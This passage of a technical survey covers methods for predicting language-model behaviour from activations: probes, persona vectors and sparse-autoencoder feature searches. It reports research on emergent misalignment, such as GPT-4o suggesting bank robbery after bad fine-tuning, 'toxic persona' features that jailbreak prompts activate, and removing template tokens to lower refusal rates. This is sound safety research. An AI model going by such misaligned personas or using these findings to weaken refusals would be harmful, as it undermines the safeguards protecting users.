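Sofroniew and colleagues used matched prompts to see how the start of a message affects later activations. In one pair, a user describes ten years of marriage and then asks about an anniversary party. The two prompts differ only in whether the user says things have been "good" or "hard" lately. At the word that differed, the gap between the prompts was largest in the early layers. Over the identical sentences that followed, the early layers showed almost no difference, while the late layers kept a substantial one. At the colon just before Claude's reply, the projection onto the "happy" direction was much higher for the "good" prompt.

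Another pair of messages differed only in a number. The user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The larger dose is dangerous, and in the late layers it raised the projection onto the "terrified" direction, most sharply at the end of the prompt. Different wording can't explain the result because the two messages share every word, but a model could in principle respond to the larger number without connecting it to the drug.

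### Where to read the activation

Each place to read the activations has its own drawback:

| Place | Comes before the reply? | What else the activation may represent |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt position | Yes | The request, and the first word of the reply |
| A newline at the end of the prompt | Yes | The request, and the layout of the text |
| First few tokens of the reply | No | Words already written, such as "Actually" |
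| Average over the whole reply | No | The reply's vocabulary, topic and length |

Only the last prompt position and the newline can support a claim about what precedes a reply. In some chat templates they are the same token, because the marker that opens the assistant's turn ends with a newline. A newline inside a reply comes before the next paragraph but after everything above it, so it is useful for studying behaviours that start partway through. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Pochinkov and colleagues that tokens where the context shifts may contain information about the next paragraph. However, steering at the line break had little effect on most of the open models in the rhyming experiments, which is a reason for caution.

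*COSMIC* (2025) gives two reasons for reading activations at the template tokens after the user's message: they contain less of the message's content, and they are close to where the model computes the first word of the reply. The method uses the last five of these positions in every layer, so a 32-layer model gives 160 candidate directions to compare on the validation set.

The template tokens also affect the behaviour itself. When Zhao and colleagues removed those that follow the user's message, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%. In the other two models, it fell by about 15 to 17 percentage points. Some of the computation behind a refusal may therefore happen at these tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

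The first tokens of a reply make the behaviour easier to predict, but the prediction may rely on the words themselves rather than on a feature that precedes the behaviour. A classifier given only the words "Actually, bats" could already make a good guess at what follows. Averaging over the whole reply makes this problem worse, because the average includes the behaviour itself. The average is more stable, though, because one token's activation depends heavily on that token, and averaging over 200 tokens reduces that dependence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies steering to short exam answers, computed directions from the average over the prompt, the last prompt token and the average over the reply, but used only the reply average in its experiments.

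Researchers can also compute a direction at some token positions and use it at another. They might average activations over replies to get a stable direction for greeting, then project the activation at the last prompt token onto it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) projected both the last prompt token's activation and the average over the reply onto the same trait directions, treating the first as the context before generation and the second as what the model expressed. Using one direction for both assumes that the model represents an upcoming greeting along much the same direction as one in progress, which researchers have to check in each study.

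### Difference of means and logistic probes

Suppose that the researchers have chosen a layer and a position. Each example $i$ now has an activation $\mathbf{h}_i$ and a label $g_i$, which is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. With $N_+$ examples of the first kind and $N_-$ of the second, the class means are

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ = \frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i:\,g_i=1}\mathbf{h}_i, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_- = \frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i:\,g_i=0}\mathbf{h}_i$$

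The direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-\rVert}$$

To classify a new prompt, the researcher projects its activation onto $\mathbf{d}$ and compares the result with the midpoint between the projections of the two means.

Suppose an invented model has activations with only three entries. The average activation is (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) before replies that greet the user and (0.5, 0.5, −1.0) before other replies. Dividing the difference, (1.5, 0, 2.0), by its length, 2.5, gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The two averages project onto this direction at 2.0 and −0.5, and the midpoint is 0.75. A new prompt gives the activation (1.5, 0.2, 0.5). Its projection is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.3, which is above the midpoint, so the method predicts a greeting.

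A logistic probe starts from the same data but learns its direction by trying to predict the labels. It has a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$, and estimates the probability of the behaviour as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)}}$$

Training chooses $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i \log p_i + (1-g_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2$$

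The first term penalises confident mistakes, and the second discourages large weights. Scaling $\mathbf{w}$ to length 1 gives the direction.

The two methods disagree when some entries vary much more than others within a class. If the activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$, the ideal weights are

$$\mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}_-)$$

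In the greeting example, suppose that the entries vary independently, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the third. The weights are then (1.5/9, 0, 2.0/1), or about (0.17, 0, 2.0), and the direction is roughly (0.08, 0, 1.0). The first entry has almost no influence on the probe because it is too noisy to help much. For the new prompt, with classes of equal size, the probe gives a probability of about 74% that the reply will contain a greeting.

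This flexibility also makes overfitting easier. A real activation has thousands of entries, and when a study has only a few hundred examples, as it may, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random. The penalty on large weights reduces overfitting, and a run with shuffled labels shows what test accuracy to expect by chance. A difference of means is less prone to overfitting, but it includes every average difference between the classes, relevant or not.

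Suppose the second entry of the invented activation represents how informal the user's message is. This entry had no effect on the direction because its average was 0.5 in both classes. If the greeted users had been more informal, with an average of 2.0, the direction would have been about (0.51, 0.51, 0.69) and the midpoint cut-off about 1.3. An informal message that won't get a greeting, with the activation (0.5, 3.0, −0.3), projects to about 1.6 on this direction, which is above the cut-off, so the method wrongly predicts a greeting. On the original direction, the same message projects to 0.06, far below the cut-off of 0.75.

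If the researcher knows the direction $\mathbf{u}$ of an unwanted feature, subtracting its share removes it:

$$\mathbf{d}' = \mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is (0, 1, 0), and subtracting the component along $\mathbf{u}$ and rescaling gives (0.6, 0, 0.8) again. Researchers usually don't have a list of the unwanted features. Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the directions along which those activations varied most, and removed enough of them to account for half the variance. This made the readings less erratic from token to token, but the main findings were the same without it. The procedure can also remove part of the behaviour's direction if the behaviour varies in the neutral text.

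### Holding out wordings as well as examples

A test on new examples can be too easy if they resemble the training examples. If a false claim is phrased in eight ways, researchers can train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat until they have tested on each one. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) changed the format more, fitting directions for five standard personality traits to questionnaire items and then testing them on single adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait. The directions separated the adjectives cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers, so they did not depend on the questionnaire's phrasing. However, a direction that detects the word "talkative" may not predict a talkative reply.

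Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of a probe that failed such a test. They wanted a direction for the emotion a character has at every moment, including when the character doesn't show it. They trained a logistic probe on five kinds of dialogue, in some of which the character hid the emotion or talked about something unrelated. On the held-out 10% of examples, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue, against 7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, its values were very low, and the passages with the highest values had little discernible emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, which the held-out examples shared.

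### Persona vectors

Writing contrasting prompts by hand for every behaviour is slow. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure that automates most of this work for character traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Given a description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite. It also writes questions whose answers could show the trait and a guide for scoring the replies. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over the replies that show the trait minus the average over those that don't.

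Later projects have reused the procedure with small changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues combined 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction for each trait, and the judge scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* kept only replies that scored at least 50 on both measures, to remove those in which the model ignored the instruction or produced nonsense. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) extended the approach to 53 traits, with 40 questions for each. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) adapted it to 275 character roles in *The Assistant Axis*. *PERSONA* (2026) mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the instructions, but reports that small open models also worked.

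An automatically computed vector may not represent everything its name suggests. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues categorized the sycophantic replies used to compute their vectors, they found few that validated the user's emotions. They attribute this partly to the questions, which gave the model more opportunity for other kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting a false premise. A "sycophantic" vector computed from these replies may therefore miss a reply that flatters an upset user.

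Researchers compute persona vectors from finished replies, so using them to anticipate a reply requires taking activations from an earlier position in the text. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a tool that does this for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, and before the first exchange the tool shows what personality to expect. For each of eight traits, the researchers used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate 400 replies from 40 questions and five pairs of positive and negative instructions. They kept replies to the positive instructions if the judge's trait score was above 50, and replies to the negative ones if it was below 50. The tool scores each trait by projecting the activation at the last token of the user's system prompt onto the persona vector.

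To evaluate these scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts for each trait, five at each of five requested levels. They measured how much of the variance in the score the requested level accounted for, a quantity called $R^2$ that runs from 0 to 1:

| Trait | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
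| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.34 |

These figures compare the score with the trait that a prompt asks for, not with the trait in the replies. A model may ignore a request to be toxic, and the score could still be high. Haiku's prompts presumably described the trait openly, so a text-only baseline might have done as well. The researchers chose layer 20 for its high average $R^2$ on these same prompts, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. They also noticed that shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the score depends on more than the trait.

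The same gap affects their experiment with 80 people, who designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. The participants' predictions differed from the projection scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but they treated the scores as the truth, so some of the differences may come from errors in the scores.

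### The colon before Claude's reply

Sofroniew and colleagues, who compared activations before a reply with activations during it, computed their directions from stories rather than conversations. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character experiences the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Because no story contained an instruction to the assistant, these directions can't represent an order to reply in a certain tone.

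In most conversations, the user and the assistant express similar emotions, so a high value before the reply could reflect either. The researchers therefore wrote eight prompts in which the two should differ. In one, a user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, and in another, a user complains that Claude's last response was useless. They measured values at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", which is the last position in the prompt. The values at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11. The value for the "loving" direction rose substantially from the first position to the second in all eight prompts, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

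Claude then wrote 20 tokens in reply to each prompt, and the researchers averaged the emotion values over those tokens. The values at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with these averages (accounting for about 76% of the variance), compared with 0.59 (about 35%) for the values at the end of the user's message. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that as the Tylenol dose in the user's message rose towards life-threatening levels, the "afraid" value at the colon went up and the "calm" value went down.

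Comparing the two positions is informative because the model has processed the whole message at both, yet values at the colon predict those in the reply much better. The correlation of 0.87 is harder to interpret. It comes from eight prompts, and part of it may reflect emotions whose values are high before and during every reply, as "loving" could be. Such an emotion would raise a correlation computed across emotions without helping to distinguish one reply from another. The researchers also used the same directions to measure values at the colon and in the reply, so the result shows that internal values persist from one to the other, not that a reader would find the predicted emotion in the text. Twenty tokens can cover "I'm concerned about this decision" but not most of the advice.

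## Searching a sparse autoencoder for features of a behaviour

If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) already exists for the model, a researcher can search its dictionary instead of computing a difference of means. The dictionary may have separate features for the greeting, the informal tone and the topic, which a difference of means combines. But it can hold millions of features, almost all of them unrelated to greeting.

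### Five steps

Most searches use the same five steps, though not always in this order:

1. Record how active each feature is at chosen positions, such as the last prompt position, under two conditions. These could be prompts that lead to a greeting and prompts that don't.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity differs between the conditions.
3. Filter out features that are rarely active, about equally active everywhere, or dependent on one wording of the prompt.
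4. Read the texts on which each remaining feature is most active, along with the tokens it promotes.
5. Steer the model with each feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

The usual score for the ranking is the difference between a feature's average activity $\bar{f}_i$ in the two conditions:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}$$

A feature that averages 3.0 before greetings and 0.4 before other replies has a $\Delta$ of 2.6. To rank features for sycophancy, *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) instead trained a probe on the SAE's output and kept the features that the probe weighted most heavily. The probe is trained on all the features together, so if two carry the same information, it may give most of the weight to one. The paper also summarised each feature by its maximum and mean over the whole input, which discards the positions where the feature was active, so the summaries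 can't be used to tell whether it was active before the behaviour.

### The features behind GPT-4o's bad behaviour

Fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) on bad advice can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, one of the most detailed searches for features in a company's own model. They compared features before and after fine-tuning, rather than across two sets of prompts.

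Their SAE has 2.1 million features and keeps only the 64 most active at each token. They trained it on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model and then applied it to the chat model. For the ranking, they used 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged each feature's activity over all tokens except the system message, and kept the 1,000 features whose average had risen most.

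They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength and had a grading model score the replies for misalignment. For the 40 features with the largest effects, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest one at which no more than 10% of the replies were incoherent. They ended up with ten features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and made the misaligned models behave better when weakened.

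The most powerful of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by increase in activity. The others ranked between 31st and 573rd, so none of the nine features whose activity increased most were among the ten. The ranking reduced 2.1 million features to a manageable number but did little to identify which of them would matter.

The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 44 prompts with examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three features for sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. A researcher who doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for could still find the main features from the fine-tuning data, but would miss others.

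The toxic persona feature is also active on prompts. A random jailbreak telling the model to adopt an unrestricted character had a 96% chance of producing higher peak activity than a random harmless instruction (an AUROC of 0.96). The test did not measure whether the model went on to play the character.

### The assistant persona feature

In December 2025, OpenAI reported on the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. The ten most effective included features for answers in question-and-answer text, for several kinds of advice and for sad news. These ten ranked from first to 950th by size of fall, and two were beyond 850th, so testing more than 1,000 features would probably have found others that worked.

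The feature that fell most was also the most effective. To steer with it, the researchers added its direction $\mathbf{d}$ to the activation at every token:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 0.4\,m\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $m$ is the median length of the activations without steering. If an activation has this length and is at right angles to $\mathbf{d}$, steering turns it by about 22 degrees and makes it 8% longer. This is a substantial change, but the misalignment and incoherence scores were both below 1% in every misaligned model. Every other feature that restored good behaviour also made the replies less coherent.

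OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. The evidence for the name comes from several sources:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Web pages on which it is most active | Instructional and explanatory writing |
| Conversations | Strongest on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message |
| Same questions answered in the role of assistant or user | Ninth among the features more active in the assistant's answers |
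| Strengthened during generation | "clear, neutral, practical advice" |
| Weakened during generation | "creative, abstract, and whimsical" |

GPT-5 wrote the descriptions of the steered answers. The web pages and the steered answers would also fit a feature for plain explanatory prose, so the evidence for the name is mostly the opening marker and the comparison of roles. Even in that comparison, eight other features distinguished the assistant more strongly.

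As described earlier, the feature is active at the start of every assistant message, which limits its use for predicting individual replies. Its activation fell after fine-tuning, which shows that it can help to distinguish a misaligned model from an ordinary one. However, the ranking averaged over many tokens, so the drop may not have occurred at the opening marker.

Weakening the best of these features made the original model misaligned only to a limited extent, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature could both cause misalignment and reduce it. OpenAI interprets this to mean that some features drive misalignment and others protect against it.

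### Starting from a difference of means

Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen ran a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open models that they had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They trained SAEs with 131,072 features but did not rank the features by activity. Instead, they averaged the model's whole activation at the last prompt position before and after fine-tuning, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scored each feature by the cosine between this difference, $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and the feature's direction:

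$$s_i = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert}$$

The same calculation works for a difference between two kinds of prompt. In the invented model from the greeting example, the difference of means was (1.5, 0, 2.0). A feature with direction (0, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.8 with this difference, a feature with direction (1, 0, 0) has 0.6, and a feature with direction (0, 1, 0) has 0. Real scores are much lower because an activation in Llama has 4,096 entries, and random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. Arditi and Chen examined the 200 features with the highest scores.

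This method suits a search for anticipatory features because it uses activations from the position just before the reply. One of the features it found in Llama was active on the opening quotation mark before discriminatory remarks, and Arditi and Chen suspect that they found it because of where they took the activations. But the score depends only on a feature's direction, so a feature can score highly even if it is inactive in both conditions. Its activity therefore needs a separate check.

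They also found that many of the features linked to misalignment became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though by less. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the model before fine-tuning can therefore pick up effects of any fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, controlled for this by comparing a model fine-tuned on bad advice with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. They searched four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using Arditi and Chen's SAEs for Llama and Qwen and Google's for two Gemma models.

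Like the OpenAI team, the researchers ranked features by how much their average activity changed, but they read the features' labels before steering. Most of the 200 features whose activity rose most were unrelated to misalignment and concerned things like punctuation, prompt structure or the layout of a conversation. The researchers used the labels to choose 126 candidates across the four models. Steering with 25 of them, about 20%, made an ordinary model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

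A feature's place in the ranking had no correlation with the effect of steering. Labels were more useful. The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features per model from the same top 200, and averaged the highest misalignment rate that each feature reached while the replies stayed coherent:

| Model | Features chosen by label | Random features from the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
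| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Three of the four effective features in Llama had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's search, although the two teams ranked features differently. Vetter and colleagues also found a counterpart to OpenAI's assistant persona feature, a Llama feature for claims about being an assistant. Strengthening this feature reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical advice.

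### Assistant, role-play and story in Gemma

All these searches compared two versions of a model. *Many Are My Names* instead compared a single model answering as the default assistant, playing a role, and telling a story. Most of the work used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 34-layer chat model from Google, with SAEs of about 65,000 features at layers 9, 17 and 22.

The researchers began with 100 everyday messages and rewrote each one to express 25 different emotions, directed in turn at the model, the user and someone else. This gave 7,500 prompts for the assistant. They then addressed the same prompts to four characters: a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Another 5,000 requests for stories brought the dataset to 42,500 prompts, each with a 50-token reply.

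They recorded features at the five template tokens between the user's message and the reply, the last of which is a newline that ends the prompt. They also recorded features at "you" in the user's message and "I" in the reply. A feature found only at "I" does not precede the reply.

The first of three filters then removed features active in fewer than 40% of samples at a template token. This threshold comes from an estimate that SAEs split one underlying feature into about 2.5 pieces, each of which might be active in only 1/2.5 of the relevant samples. For pronouns, the threshold was 60%, because a message can contain several pronouns and a feature counted as active if it was active at any of them.

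The second filter removed features that were about equally common everywhere. For each feature, let $p_k$ be the share of its activity (how often it was active, not how strongly) that falls in category $k$, where the six categories are the assistant, the four characters and stories. The filter used the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} p_k \ln p_k$$

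A feature found in only one category has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally common in all six has an entropy of 1. The researchers discarded features with an entropy above 0.95. A feature equally common in five categories and absent from the sixth has an entropy of about 0.90, so it would be kept.

The third filter, which they applied only at the template tokens, tested whether a feature depended on the wording of the request. They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as", and reworded the story requests or supplied an opening for the model to continue. They kept a feature if it was still active in at least 40% of samples. They also kept story features that failed only when they supplied an opening, but analysed these separately.

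Finally, they steered with each remaining feature on 12 new prompts, four for each setting. They added or subtracted twice the feature's highest activation in the dataset and generated three replies per prompt in each direction, for a total of 72 steered replies per feature. A judge model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with 36 unsteered replies and described any consistent change. They then divided the steered replies into six groups of 12, one for each combination of setting and steering direction. They kept a feature if the judge found its effect in at least 10 of the 12 replies in at least two groups.

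| Layer | Features active at the recorded positions | Features left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11,755 | 108 |
| 17 | 31,357 | 225 |
| 22 | 26,364 | 196 |

Fewer than 1% of the features remained at each layer. Most of the remaining features that made characters act like an assistant were common in both assistant and role-play samples but nearly absent from stories. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every character. This is good evidence that the characters share something with the assistant, but the feature is active too often to predict which replies will comfort the user.

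Two features in layer 9 are more promising. Feature 4360 is mainly active on the newline just before the reply and on only 1–3% of tokens overall. Feature 133 stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. The researchers repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a similar feature there, number 101460 in layer 15, which is active between the turns. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at any token:

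| Setting | Gemma 4360 | Gemma 133 | Llama 101460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Janitor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Teacher | 98.3 | 45.0 | 99.8 |
| Robot | 90.8 | 97.5 | 99.9 |
| Dog | 96.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Story on request | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Continuing a given story | 20.5 | 100 | 85.8 |

The researchers call the state linked to these features "immersive simulation mode". When they strengthened the Llama feature, an elven archivist described herself as "honored to serve within the hallowed halls of this magnificent library". When they weakened it, she became an expert in information management.

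The high percentages are weak evidence of prediction, because the user has asked for a role or a story and a text-only baseline could detect the request. The assistant samples are more informative because the user asked for neither. Feature 133 was active in up to 23% of samples in which the user expressed stress, up to 16% of those with anger, and about 6% of those in which the user was playful. The researchers read these samples and found that Gemma sometimes replied in a theatrical style, with stage directions. They don't report how often the theatrical style follows when the feature is active, which a test of prediction would need.

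### Drift over ten turns

To see how the features behave in longer conversations, the researchers had Qwen-3.7 Max play the user for ten turns. Twelve conversations began with an emotional message and kept that tone, and twelve began with a neutral message.

In Gemma, feature 133 was high from the first emotional turn. It averaged 72% of its usual role-play level in the emotional conversations and 0.9% in the neutral ones. The Llama feature started at zero in the emotional conversations, reached its role-play level by the fourth turn and stayed there. It remained negligible in the neutral conversations.

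The researchers chose the emotional messages because they activated the features in Gemma, so Gemma's immediate rise was expected. The rise in Llama is more interesting, because the researchers did not choose the messages for their effect on Llama and measured this feature between turns, before each reply. But by the time the feature rose, the prompt also included several more emotional messages from the simulated user and any theatrical replies Llama had already given. The feature may respond to this accumulated text as well as contributing to the next reply.

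In three of the twelve emotional conversations, Llama kept repeating safety refusals even though the feature was active. The researchers suggest that another mechanism, perhaps one for refusal, can override the feature. They describe the experiment as a small pilot.

### Labels, judges and missing features

A label written by a language model may miss what a feature does when it is less active, and it depends on which texts the model sees. OpenAI's researchers would have labelled their assistant persona feature as one for instructional writing if they had looked only at web pages. A label may also describe where in a conversation a feature is active but not what it does there. Neuronpedia labels one Qwen feature as a marker of where assistant messages start, which doesn't explain why the tokens the feature promotes most include "aging", "omit" and "relaxed".

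Some projects nevertheless rely on labels to choose features. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selected features for sycophancy by their written descriptions. *Less is Enough* (2026) gave a language model each feature's name and some example texts, and asked whether the feature could be used to judge sycophancy. The prompt included the instruction to "be as subjective as possible", presumably a slip for "objective". In Vetter and colleagues' results, choosing features by label worked much better than choosing at random, but about four in five of the features chosen by label still failed.

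Ranking can also select features for individual words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature chosen by contrast may track a cue token that often accompanies the behaviour. Steering with that feature makes the cue more likely, and the rest of the reply may follow from the cue. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a refusal direction broke down into features for formal and apologetic language. Only one of these features produced the opening token that carried the causal effect, and it was active on every refusal but also on 49% of wrong answers.

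The AI judge is another weak point. In *Many Are My Names*, a person checked 191 of the steered replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, which were about 92% accurate when measured against that person's own. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the replies. However, the first person did see the judge's description of the effect for each group of replies. The check therefore shows that the judge could recognise the effect it had described, but not that someone who saw only the replies would have described the same effect.

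Selecting features by the effect of steering produces false positives. The researchers ran the same steering test on 50 random directions per layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed at layers 9, 17 and 22. Steering strongly enough in almost any direction changes the text in some consistent way. But most of the random effects were hard to classify, and none made the model act more like an assistant. The type of effect a feature has is therefore better evidence than whether it passes the test.

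A search that keeps only features with large steering effects can discard useful ones. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, found a feature in Qwen that predicted a type of answer called "resistance" with a score of 0.83 out of 1. Turning the feature on changed only about 3% of answers, so such a search would discard it, although it might serve well as an early warning.

A search also can't find a feature that the SAE never learned. *The Culture Within* predicted resistance from all the active SAE features with scores of 0.72 in Llama and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 from the full activation, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. An SAE trained on a base model may have no feature for something that the model learned only as an assistant. Arditi and Chen compared SAEs trained on different data for the same Llama layer, and the ones trained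 on general text seemed to have far fewer features linked to misalignment than the ones trained on conversations.

A dictionary that covers a behaviour may still split it among many features. The 40% threshold in the Gemma study allows for two or three pieces, but it could exclude every piece of a feature split into five. Public SAEs also cover only some layers. They are usually trained on one token's activation at a time, so unlike SAEs trained on longer spans, they are not directly trained to represent properties of a whole reply. Even so, several features that Wang and colleagues found were active over long stretches of text.

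## Autoencoders trained on whole turns and passages

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on single tokens fills much of its dictionary with features for words, punctuation and grammar. Several groups have changed what the SAE must reconstruct or predict so that more of its features represent the subject or tone of a whole passage. The resulting features describe finished text better in most tests, but these groups have done little to check whether the features are also active before a reply begins.

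### Why single-token training favours words

Training an ordinary SAE minimises the average reconstruction error over all tokens, so it favours features that reduce the error often or by a large amount. For example, a feature for "the" might reduce the squared error by 20 on the 4% of tokens where it is active, while a feature for a critical tone might reduce it by 1 on the 2% of tokens that belong to critical replies. The feature for "the" would then reduce the average error by 0.8, forty times the tone feature's 0.02, although the tone feature is more useful for studying replies.

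Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found a similar imbalance in a large collection of web text, where many short token sequences occurred more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence. They also found that activations closely resemble those the latest token produces on its own. They ran each token through a model alone, after a start-of-text marker, and compared the results with the activations at the end of 38,000 prompts. More than 20% of the time, the closest match in the vocabulary was the prompt's own last token or a near-identical one. This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activation.

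They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly rebuild common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild common pairs. Their remedy is a table with one learned vector $\mathbf{v}$ for each token in the vocabulary, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{token}(t)} + \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_t$ is the ordinary reconstruction from the active features, which only have to account for what the token itself does not. With the table, the SAE needed about 25% fewer active features to reconstruct equally well. The researchers also rated 20 features from each SAE from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE they came from. For one common type of SAE, the table raised the average rating from 1.7 to 3.0. The sample is small, and many of the new features were still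 about form, such as a comma inside brackets.

Every conversation that uses a given template has the same token at the last prompt position, so that token's contribution cancels out when researchers compare prompts, for example by ranking features by their difference in average activity. But if most of the SAE's features represent words, few may be left to represent what differs between the prompts.

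### Agreement between neighbouring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, still use the activation at a single token but encourage part of the dictionary to change slowly. They reason that the subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the grammar changes. They reserve 20% of the features as high-level features, whose values at token $t$ form the vector $\mathbf{z}_t$. The SAE rebuilds each activation twice, once from the high-level features alone and once from all of them:

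$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t^{\text{high}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert\mathbf{x}_t - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_t^{\text{all}}\rVert_2^2$$

Another loss compares neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbours, where $s$ is the cosine between two vectors, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(i)})\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(s(\mathbf{z}_t^{(i)},\mathbf{z}_{t-1}^{(j)})\right)}$$

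plus a matching term with the two tokens swapped. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its neighbour more than those of tokens from other pairs. Without the other pairs, training could satisfy the loss with features that never change.

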